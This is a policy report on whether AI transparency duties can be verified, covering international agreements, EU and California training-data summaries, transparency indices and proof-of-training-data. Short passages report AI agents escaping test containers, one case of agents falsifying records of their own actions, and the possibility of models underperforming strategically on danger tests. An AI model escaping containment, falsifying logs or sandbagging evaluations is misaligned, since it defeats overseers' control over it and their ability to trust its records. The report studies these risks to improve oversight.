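# Transparency as a verifiable mechanism for compliance with international AI law

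## What makes a transparency duty checkable

A transparency obligation is a legal or agreed duty to give specified information about an artificial intelligence (AI) system to the public, a regulator or another state. In *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025) read 129 enacted and proposed rules, nine in ten of them from the United States and the rest from Europe and Canada, and found that transparency was a central means of limiting harm. The duties in their sample ranged from simple disclosure to inventories, audits and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

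"Transparency" has no settled legal meaning. Müller notes in *Transparency of Artificial Intelligence* that regulators use the term alongside "explainability" and "interpretability", sometimes as synonyms and sometimes with quite different meanings. The harder problem for compliance is a practical one: the company that develops a system usually holds most of the evidence about it, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe what the company discloses.

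Whether a transparency duty can be checked depends largely on who receives the information. Some duties are owed to the public. Since August 2026, EU rules have required chatbot operators to tell users that they are dealing with AI, as RTTNews reported in *New AI Act Rules Come Into Force In European Union* (2026). Even this simple duty is hard for users to check, because someone who sees no notice cannot tell whether they are talking to a human or to a chatbot whose operator is breaking the law. Other duties serve several audiences. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes an obligation to document systems so that users, regulators and auditors can all understand their capabilities and limits. Auditors can also read information that should not be public, so Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose full reports for company boards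 and some regulators, with redacted versions for outsiders. When the recipient is another state, the nearest precedents come from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks as a third party, independent of the party making the claim.

### The law as it stands in December 2026

The term "international AI law" loosely covers rules that differ widely in legal force. The one binding treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. In September 2026 it had 21 signatures, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), but only one of the five ratifications it needs to take effect, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU's AI Act is a binding regulation that also applies to foreign companies serving the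 EU market, and it gives the European Commission the power to inspect models. California also has binding duties. Much of the rest is voluntary, including the accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026, which has no formal enforcement mechanism.

No international body has a general power to inspect AI systems. The United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and a scientific panel, which gives them common evidence. But Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that states still had to agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A day earlier, he had asked for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework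 to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

In an open letter in October, some 400 scientists called for a body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an international agency. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, sees little hope at present that China and the United States will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of development, and argues for an international standards organisation instead. These are still proposals, so for now anyone who wants to know how checking works in practice has to look mainly at regional and state law.

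### Disclosure, evaluation, verification and audit

Disclosure, evaluation, verification and audit are often confused. Disclosure means that the developer hands over information, and it involves no outside check. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and either the developer or an outsider may run it. Verification means that someone other than the party making a claim checks whether the claim is true. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company's figure for the computation it used in training. An audit is broader. An independent examiner uses evaluations and verified facts to determine whether the developer meets stated requirements, then reports a conclusion.

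*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a declaration can be false, or it can be truthful but describe conduct that breaks the rules. Verification exposes a false declaration, but an auditor must also compare the facts with a standard to identify a breach that was truthfully declared.

Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure will never be enough for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Many relevant details are properly confidential, interpreting them takes expertise, and other industries have had mixed results from letting companies assess themselves. Several of the group work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some stake in the conclusion. The confidentiality argument still holds, because a public report cannot contain instructions for defeating a safeguard.

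### Five conditions

An outsider can check a transparency duty when five conditions hold:

1. The claim is specific enough to be false.
2. The evidence comes from the real system.
3. The evidence is complete.
4. The checker has independence, skill and access.
5. Failure has a consequence.

Many existing texts are not specific enough to check. The OECD's recommendation on AI calls for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", and it is hard to imagine a disclosure that clearly breaches it. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets a developer decide that it is not appropriate. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) illustrates a more specific claim, that an image classifier keeps a required accuracy when testers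 add a specified amount of noise to the pictures. Anyone with the classifier, the pictures and the noise can check this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that legislators should not demand disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also build the means of verifying them. Narrow claims are easier to check, but they are also easier to satisfy without making anything safer.

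A checker needs independence, skill and access, and having one does not make up for lacking another. For independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between audit work and industry. Skill is scarce in government. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* finds few if any AI experts in the agencies concerned and expects the burden of checking to fall on people who sue. Access can fail for contractual as well as technical reasons. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and judged that six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking (standardised testing), either outright or through clauses against competing products. Cohere, whose terms explicitly forbid benchmarking, had the highest percentage score for transparency of the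 nine.

The obvious sanction is a fine, but a lost contract or a lawsuit may also be enough. Verified facts about training data, for instance, can support a claim for breach of copyright or privacy. Without any such sanction, a developer can carry on as before even after a checker establishes that its statement was false.

### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "before release we ran test T on model M and it scored below the limit." Much of what companies now report about dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, resembles this sentence. Although it looks specific, a checker still has to settle five things to verify it.

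**Which model.** A company can keep a product's name while changing the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the standing instructions that precede a user's message, the filters on the model's answers, or the routing that decides which model handles a request. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall found no way, at any of the nine companies they studied, to match the model being served with the one in the company's safety documents. Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results, so a lack of testing does not explain this. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not identify which of the dated versions that customers can call produced them.

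Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is the cautious way to support a claim that scores are below a limit, because if the highest is below it, so are all the others. However, it does not give the score of the version on sale. One person did the scoring for the study and a co-author audited the evidence, so the companies' exact totals deserve less weight than the zeros, which were also tested by a search for counterexamples.

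Even a single report may mix results from different models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind Llama 4 used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. A checker needs a fixed identifier for the files under test and a way to confirm that customers get the same files. The hosting company Replicate already supplies such an identifier by labeling each deployment with a content hash, a short code that changes if the files change. An evaluator who records the code can later confirm an exact match. Cryptographic methods can extend the idea to models whose weights stay secret.

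A test's name is not enough to interpret its score, which also depends on the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the grading, and whether the testers used a version that refuses dangerous requests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what a report on a chemical or biological danger test should contain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared published reports with that standard and found that practice varied considerably between developers. Some of its suggested fixes were simple, such as stating the number of questions or how human experts had scored. Publishing sample questions could help an attacker, so the paper suggests giving the full details to an independent third party.

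The limit needs the same scrutiny as the test, because a developer who picks it after seeing the score can always choose one that gives a pass. The same paper therefore recommends that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk. A checker should ask for the questions, the settings, the grading rules and a dated record of the limit.

**Whether the developer reported all runs.** According to *GardenBench* (2026), companies tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and to leave weaker results undisclosed. With a danger test the temptation is to pick out low scores instead, and a little arithmetic shows how far that can go. Take a test of 100 questions with a limit of 50 correct answers, and a model whose true success rate is 55%. By chance alone, a single run will come out below 50 about 13% of the time. If the developer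 makes five independent runs and reports only the lowest, the chance of a passing score is

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵ ≈ 0.50.

The published number would be genuine, so to detect the selection, a checker needs a log of every run, including those the developer abandoned. Preferably, the checker would also have records of computing use to compare with the log, because a run missing from the log still used processor time. The log also needs protection from the system being tested. Trager recounts that OpenAI agents that had escaped their containers found a way to falsify records of their actions.

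To verify that a model was tested before release, a checker needs at least the dates of the last change to the model, the test and the release. If training continued after the test, the score describes an earlier version of the model. Limited time also restricts what outside evaluators can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse once those no longer hold.

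A developer's account of a test can be accurate in every other respect and still mislead if the test doesn't measure the danger. *The Benchmark Trap* describes developers training on examples that closely resemble the test, so that a high score reflects something like memorisation. A low score can also mislead, because the prompts may have been poor, the model may have refused questions that it could answer, or it may have underperformed strategically, a possibility that Brundage and colleagues raise for more capable systems. Logs can't resolve these doubts, so the checker needs people who understand the harm in question and the freedom to design other tests. Their conclusion will be a judgement about the evidence, which others may reasonably dispute.

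### Access and the two errors

With black-box access, a checker can send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. With white-box access, the checker can also examine the model's weights and internal workings, and Charnock and colleagues include permission to fine-tune the model (train it further). "Grey-box" access falls between the two, but the term has more than one meaning. Charnock and colleagues use it for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs and settings of a deployed product, without the model's internals. A statute that granted "grey-box access" without defining it would invite a dispute about what the term covers.

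A model's weights contain no record of how many times somebody ran a test. To find that out, a checker needs what auditors call outside-the-box access, meaning access to documents, code and internal results. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has neither the weights nor this access at first. *AI Forensics* treats that regulator as the standard case of a black-box investigator, who depends on the company's cooperation for any deeper access.

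A check can give false assurance by missing a real danger, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that does not exist. A stricter limit catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors. Charnock and colleagues explain that safety filters on a commercial product may hide a model's capabilities from testers, and usage caps may leave too few trials for sound statistics. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can train away its refusals and test what it can do without them. More time especially helps reduce false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a startling result before reporting it.

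Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Those next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and knowledge of its safety filters would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think that restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms can probably contain these risks. They base this largely on practice in other industries. They accept that the more ambitious technical methods, which would let a checker learn a result without seeing the underlying secrets, still need to become more efficient at large scale.

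### Transparency is not security

Even a true, complete and verified disclosure prevents harm only if it reaches someone able to act on it in time. If model M had scored above the limit and the developer had disclosed this, the public would know of a danger, but the release would still go ahead unless the developer held it back or an authority had the power to stop it.

Transparency duties can take effect too late to prevent an incident. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts that during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, AI agents escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the systems had not yet reached customers, a duty to report test results before release would have come too late, and an incident report can only follow the event. Reports can still help others avoid a repetition,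 which is why Guterres has asked for more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. The same article describes an argument by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University that a sufficiently capable model changes the threat as soon as it is released, before there is any incident to report. Fusco would have developers notify a regulator confidentially and limit access where a serious cyber capability coincides with foreseeable exposure. If the developer has published the weights, even prompt disclosure may be of little use, since nobody can recall them.

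A different problem arises when a government has the power to act but lacks good information. In June, a reported method of bypassing the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, caused concern, and the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it.

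## International agreements that rely on self-reporting

Governments and companies have made several international commitments on AI transparency since 2023. In each case, whoever makes the commitment also reports on whether they have kept it. Governments do the reporting under the Council of Europe's convention, while companies do most of it under the Hiroshima reporting framework, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call.

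### The Council of Europe convention

Article 8 of the convention obliges each party (a state that has joined, or the EU) to have "adequate" transparency and oversight requirements for AI systems, suited to the context and the risks. The only concrete example it gives is identifying AI-generated content, which TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* also mentions. A government that only required labels on AI-generated images could argue that this was adequate for the risks it saw, and the other parties would struggle to prove otherwise.

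Under Article 26, each party must also have independent oversight bodies with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. These bodies could in principle examine actual AI systems closely, but each government chooses its own oversight bodies. The other parties receive a report under Article 24, through the Conference of the Parties, within two years of the government joining and periodically after that. The report covers the measures the government has taken and need not describe any particular AI system. The conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. As Portfolio notes, it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, although it could gradually build common expectations.

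The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", and the party must declare which. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU attached a declaration on private companies to its ratification, and Ukraine opted for other measures when it signed in May 2025. Private companies build most frontier models, so this choice largely determines how far the convention applies to those models.

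Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, provided that these activities comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A truthful report that met every requirement could therefore omit a military model, an intelligence agency's system and much pre-release laboratory work.

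By September 2026 none of these duties had taken effect. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe, the convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the fifth ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first government reports might not be due until 2029.

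Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio describes an argument by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, that the AI convention is "expressive hard law", binding in form but so far working mainly as a signal. By signing, a government can present itself as a supporter of human rights in AI before it changes any domestic rule.

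### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct of 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a questionnaire in which organisations report how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the questionnaire's 39 questions, which cover seven areas, including how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, manages incidents and labels AI-generated content. The questionnaire has no page limit or fixed format, and each organisation decides whether to write about particular models or the whole company.

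The OECD publishes the reports submitted under the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework and analyses them as a group, but the process includes no outside check on whether the answers are true. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a second version of the questionnaire is meant to attract a wider range of organisations, and reports submitted by 1 September 2026 will be used in the next review.

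Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists thirteen companies that promised at the launch to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports, nine from Japan, seven from the United States and the rest from six other countries. The OECD now counts 25 reports in the first round. Most respondents were large companies, but three had fewer than ten employees. Only organisations based in OECD countries, in members of the Global Partnership on AI or in places that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI may take part. China belongs to none of these groups, so companies based there are excluded.

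The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, used 20 of the reports. Leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to the OECD press text that a transatlantic business chamber republished as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. That may well be true, but the evidence is the companies' own accounts, and reporting was voluntary.

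Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, gathered 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for major developers. They judged most of the answers high-level and difficult to verify. Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate practices already in use from those they were planning or piloting. Thirteen reports described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with material on specific models, and only one focused on models. A company that reports only that it red-teams its models, without publishing a score for a named test on a named model, gives a checker no specific result to try to rerun.

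The wording of the questions partly explains the lack of detail. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", and on privacy, for instance, companies tended to reply that they had policies without saying much about what the policies required. But the respondents' choices also mattered. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they have the capacity to give more. Some developers of general-purpose models sent readers to documents on their own websites instead of answering directly. A company can edit those pages later, and unless someone has kept a copy, readers cannot tell what it claimed when it filed the report.

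### The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining what level of severe risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, two of the signatories were Chinese, but the Chinese government did not join the commitments that other states made in Seoul.

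Outsiders can grade a safety framework once it is published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 58% for transparency. Microsoft's framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and promises to publish information about each model's limitations, evaluations and risk classification. But the grade covers only what the framework promises, so a company could earn it without publishing anything further. Microsoft also promises to protect hazardous and commercially sensitive information, and in practice it decides which information qualifies.

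Olson argued in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, should have turned such pledges into requirements to test systems before release and share the results. The summit instead produced a general statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil-society organisations joined them, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The United Kingdom and the United States took part in the meeting but are not listed as signatories. Japan is not listed either, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety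 declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names it as an endorser. China, Google and Meta had not signed either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that the developers promised to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build ways to shut the models down. The promise of outside testing applies only "where appropriate". Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. These channels may expose more omissions than the repository, because an employee may know of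 a bad result that the company left out.

The Call sets no deadlines. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué specified neither a timetable nor sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

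### The five conditions applied

None of the four instruments meets all five conditions for a checkable duty.

| Instrument | Specific claim | Evidence from the real system | Complete evidence | Capable, independent checker | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Weak: "adequate" measures | Not required in reports between parties | No: defence and much security work excluded | National bodies only | Criticism from other parties |
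| Hiroshima framework | Rarely | Rarely: mostly company policies | No: respondents choose what to include | None | None |
| Seoul commitments | Partly: each company sets its own limits | Varies by company | No: companies choose what to publish | No common checker | Loss of reputation |
| Paris Call | Partly: standard formats planned | Possible through outside testing | No, though whistleblowers may help | Outside experts, "where appropriate" | None stated |

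Guterres's call for a global framework, made in Barbados on 23 November 2026, addresses the gap in the fourth condition. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as wanting the framework "backed by independent and credible oversight". Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested starting with common safety standards, a risk assessment system and minimum requirements for independent oversight. The call does not bind any state, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. According to Digi24, the rivalry between the United States and China is likely to make agreement difficult.

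### The case for and against self-reporting

Self-reporting has attracted a wide range of participants. The Hiroshima framework included tiny firms as well as Google, the Seoul commitments included Chinese companies, and the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan all signed the convention despite their different approaches to regulation. Self-reporting also lets governments keep those differences. Libnanews reported that, after the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. None of the agreements required outside inspection, so it is hard to know how many of these participants would have accepted it. But the convention's slow ratification suggests that even a light binding duty is much harder to secure than a signature, although parliamentary approval also takes time.

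Reporting can benefit the organisation that does it, even if outsiders don't believe its answers. Hiroshima participants described several internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Bogen and colleagues explain that filling in the questionnaire can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and find gaps in its policies.

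Voluntary reporting can also be a step toward law. Saeri and colleagues point to climate reporting, in which companies at first disclosed their emissions in inconsistent formats. A task force issued common recommendations in 2017, and mandatory international standards later incorporated them. They also cite research on a UK rule that made listed companies report emissions in their annual reports, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. That rule dates from 2013, before the task force existed, so the result is evidence for compulsory reporting but provides little evidence about the voluntary stage. Emissions are also easier to compare than AI risks because they have a common unit.

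The main objection to self-reporting is that companies choose what to disclose. Saeri and colleagues examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals in conflict with human ones. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not publicly listed. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it in public, but an outsider who has only the documents cannot distinguish it from a company that has ignored the risk.

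There is also no penalty for giving a vague answer or never filing a report. Any pressure has to come from customers, investors and competitors, who need comparable answers before they can reward the better companies. But according to Bogen and colleagues, researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the Hiroshima reports. Companies may resist closer comparison if it would show where they are weaker than their peers.

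Bogen and colleagues recommend clearer minimum expectations, more quantitative measures and stronger verification. These changes would make false or empty answers easier to spot, but they could discourage some companies from volunteering. Companies with a legal duty to report can be asked harder questions without being allowed to opt out.

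## Training-data summaries and public transparency scores

Since August 2025, the EU has required nearly every developer that places a general-purpose AI model on its market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. A similar law took effect in California in January 2026. Training data is well suited to a verifiable disclosure rule because a company either used a given dataset or did not, and it should have records of this.

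### What the two laws require

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that companies must complete. Companies first identify the provider and the model, then report the amount of data in each medium in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), so one model could have been trained on ten thousand times as much text as another in the same range.

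The form then requires companies to describe their sources, in more or less detail depending on the kind. Companies must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used in a given medium. If they ran crawlers (programs that visit websites and copy the content), they must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. For data licensed from rightsholders, a company need only say that it has licences and which media they cover. Companies need not name private datasets from other suppliers unless the public already knows about them. A final part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The form does not require companies to list individual works or the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

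Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their training-data summaries. For newer models, the Commission's AI Office has been able since August 2026 to demand corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a company has completed the form correctly, but under the notice it cannot check whether the company used any particular work.

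California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. The court extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) list twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their rough size, when the data was collected, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law does not prescribe a form for the summary. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to search, while Anthropic gave more detail.

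### One summary, tested

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. It is seven pages long and follows the Commission's form.

| What the summary states | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|
| The text data exceed 10 trillion tokens | Nothing, without OpenAI's records |
| The data include text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | Very little, because the summary does not say which dated versions of the archive OpenAI used |
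| OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, is designed to respect robots.txt, a file in which site owners state what crawlers may copy | A site owner can forbid GPTBot and then watch the server's logs for visits |
| The main crawled domains include research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals" | Only that this does not answer the question, which asks for domain names |
| OpenAI crawled from about March 2013 to May 2026 | Whether the dates fit what else is known about the company |

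The claim about robots.txt is the easiest to test, since OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that GPTBot uses. But a server log with no requests from those addresses only shows that GPTBot did not crawl that site during the test. The same page could still have reached the model through Common Crawl or a purchased dataset.

Some problems are visible from the document alone. The stated crawling period begins more than two years before OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either someone else gathered the oldest material or the date refers to something other than OpenAI's crawling. OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether user interactions with the model helped to train it, but in the next box it ticked "yes" for its other products and named ChatGPT, where people also type prompts to OpenAI's models. The form offers only "yes" and "no" for whether the company has commercial licences from rightsholders,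 but OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "Other".

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla have developed a system for grading training-data summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, break the summary template into 242 points and score each answer for qualities such as clarity and completeness. In January 2026 they found only four documents labelled as summaries, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still appeared to need one. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

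The prospect of fines has probably helped to produce more documents, but large developers still give little detail. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Smaller or publicly backed projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus, have received most of the top grades. A high grade can also reflect the limits of the template, which requires very little information about licensed data. Bria AI scored well with a model that it said used only such data.

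### Goals, enforcement and conduct

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, which a Stanford group published in January 2026, suggests that such summaries may disappoint because of three gaps between what legislators want and what they get.

The specification gap lies between a law's goal and the information it requires. Suppose a patient wants to know whether a model was trained on her posts in a medical forum. AB 2013 requires the developer to disclose whether its datasets include personal information. For a model trained on much of the web, the answer will almost always be yes, so she still won't know whether her own posts were used. She would need "membership access", a way to submit a piece of text and learn whether it was in the training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* found no current law that requires this.

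AB 2013 requires disclosure but does not put any agency in charge of enforcing it. California's attorney general can probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is much harder than showing that a company used their work. A frank summary, however, might give a copyright holder evidence for a far larger claim, so a developer could reasonably decide that breaking the disclosure law puts less money at risk than complying with it.

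The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing conduct. The Stanford group gives the example of a US law that made sesame a declared allergen, after which more products listed it as an ingredient, because manufacturers were less likely to be punished for overreporting than for underreporting. Developers can respond to data laws in the same way. In its AB 2013 statement, Google says its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. That would be true of almost any large dataset, and publishing it puts little pressure on Google to choose its data differently.

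The evidence for this last gap comes mostly from food labels, home loans and privacy notices, and AB 2013 had only just taken effect when the paper appeared. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests writing disclosures for journalists, academics and charities who can interpret them for everyone else. The Dublin grades are an early example.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known public score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares the developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks). It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover the resources used to build the model, including data, labour and computation; the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and its distribution and use after release. Ten indicators in the original edition dealt with data, including its size and whether it contained copyrighted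 or personal material.

The index team chooses the indicators and companies, gathers information, scores it and discusses the scores with the companies, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched public sources, but they later began asking developers to submit reports. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

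The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. IBM scored highest in the 2025 edition, with 95, and Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 each. The team had changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall since 2024 does not necessarily mean that individual companies became more secretive.

The index measures what companies disclose, not whether it is true. A developer that names its data sources earns the point even if it has left one out, and IBM earned its score of 95 by answering the index's questions. The total also combines information that different readers need. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* objects that it is unclear which protection, such as copyright or privacy, each indicator is meant to serve. Still, the index can show where companies disclose nothing, and others can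 later check a specific published answer and may find it false.

### Proof of training data

To confirm such an answer, a checker needs evidence that connects the stated data to the finished model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to provide it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They call it proof-of-training-data, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer commits to the random numbers that will set the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so that it cannot choose them later to suit a false story.
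2. During training, it records the data and settings, and saves the weights at regular intervals. These saved copies are called checkpoints.
3. It gives the checker cryptographic commitments to the records, short codes that expose any later change.
4. The checker picks some segments of the run, each lying between two checkpoints. Starting from the earlier checkpoint, the checker trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the later one.
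5. For segments that would cost too much to re-run, the checker uses a statistical test. Models temporarily fit the data they have just seen unusually well, so data that the developer really used should leave a trace in the next checkpoint.

The 2023 experiments used published checkpoints from the Pythia family of models and a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights), which the researchers trained on public web text. The researchers then posed as a dishonest developer, for instance by claiming to have trained on data that the model had never seen or by joining checkpoints from unrelated runs. Their tests caught a wide variety of these attacks, including all the known ones against an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning, but could miss small additions of undeclared data. The models were tiny by today's standards, so the results show that the idea can work but give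 little indication of its cost for a frontier model.

Two honest runs rarely match exactly, because different processors add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The checker therefore has to tolerate small discrepancies, but a small amount of hidden data can produce a discrepancy of the same size. Arun and colleagues addressed this in *Verde* (2025) with software that fixes the order of the arithmetic, so that different hardware gives identical results. In their scheme, several companies run the same job, and if they disagree, a referee finds the first step where their results diverge and repeats only that step. Settling a dispute takes little computation, but an honest company has to repeat the whole run first. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* still lists, as a subject for research, proofs that every training step used only committed data.

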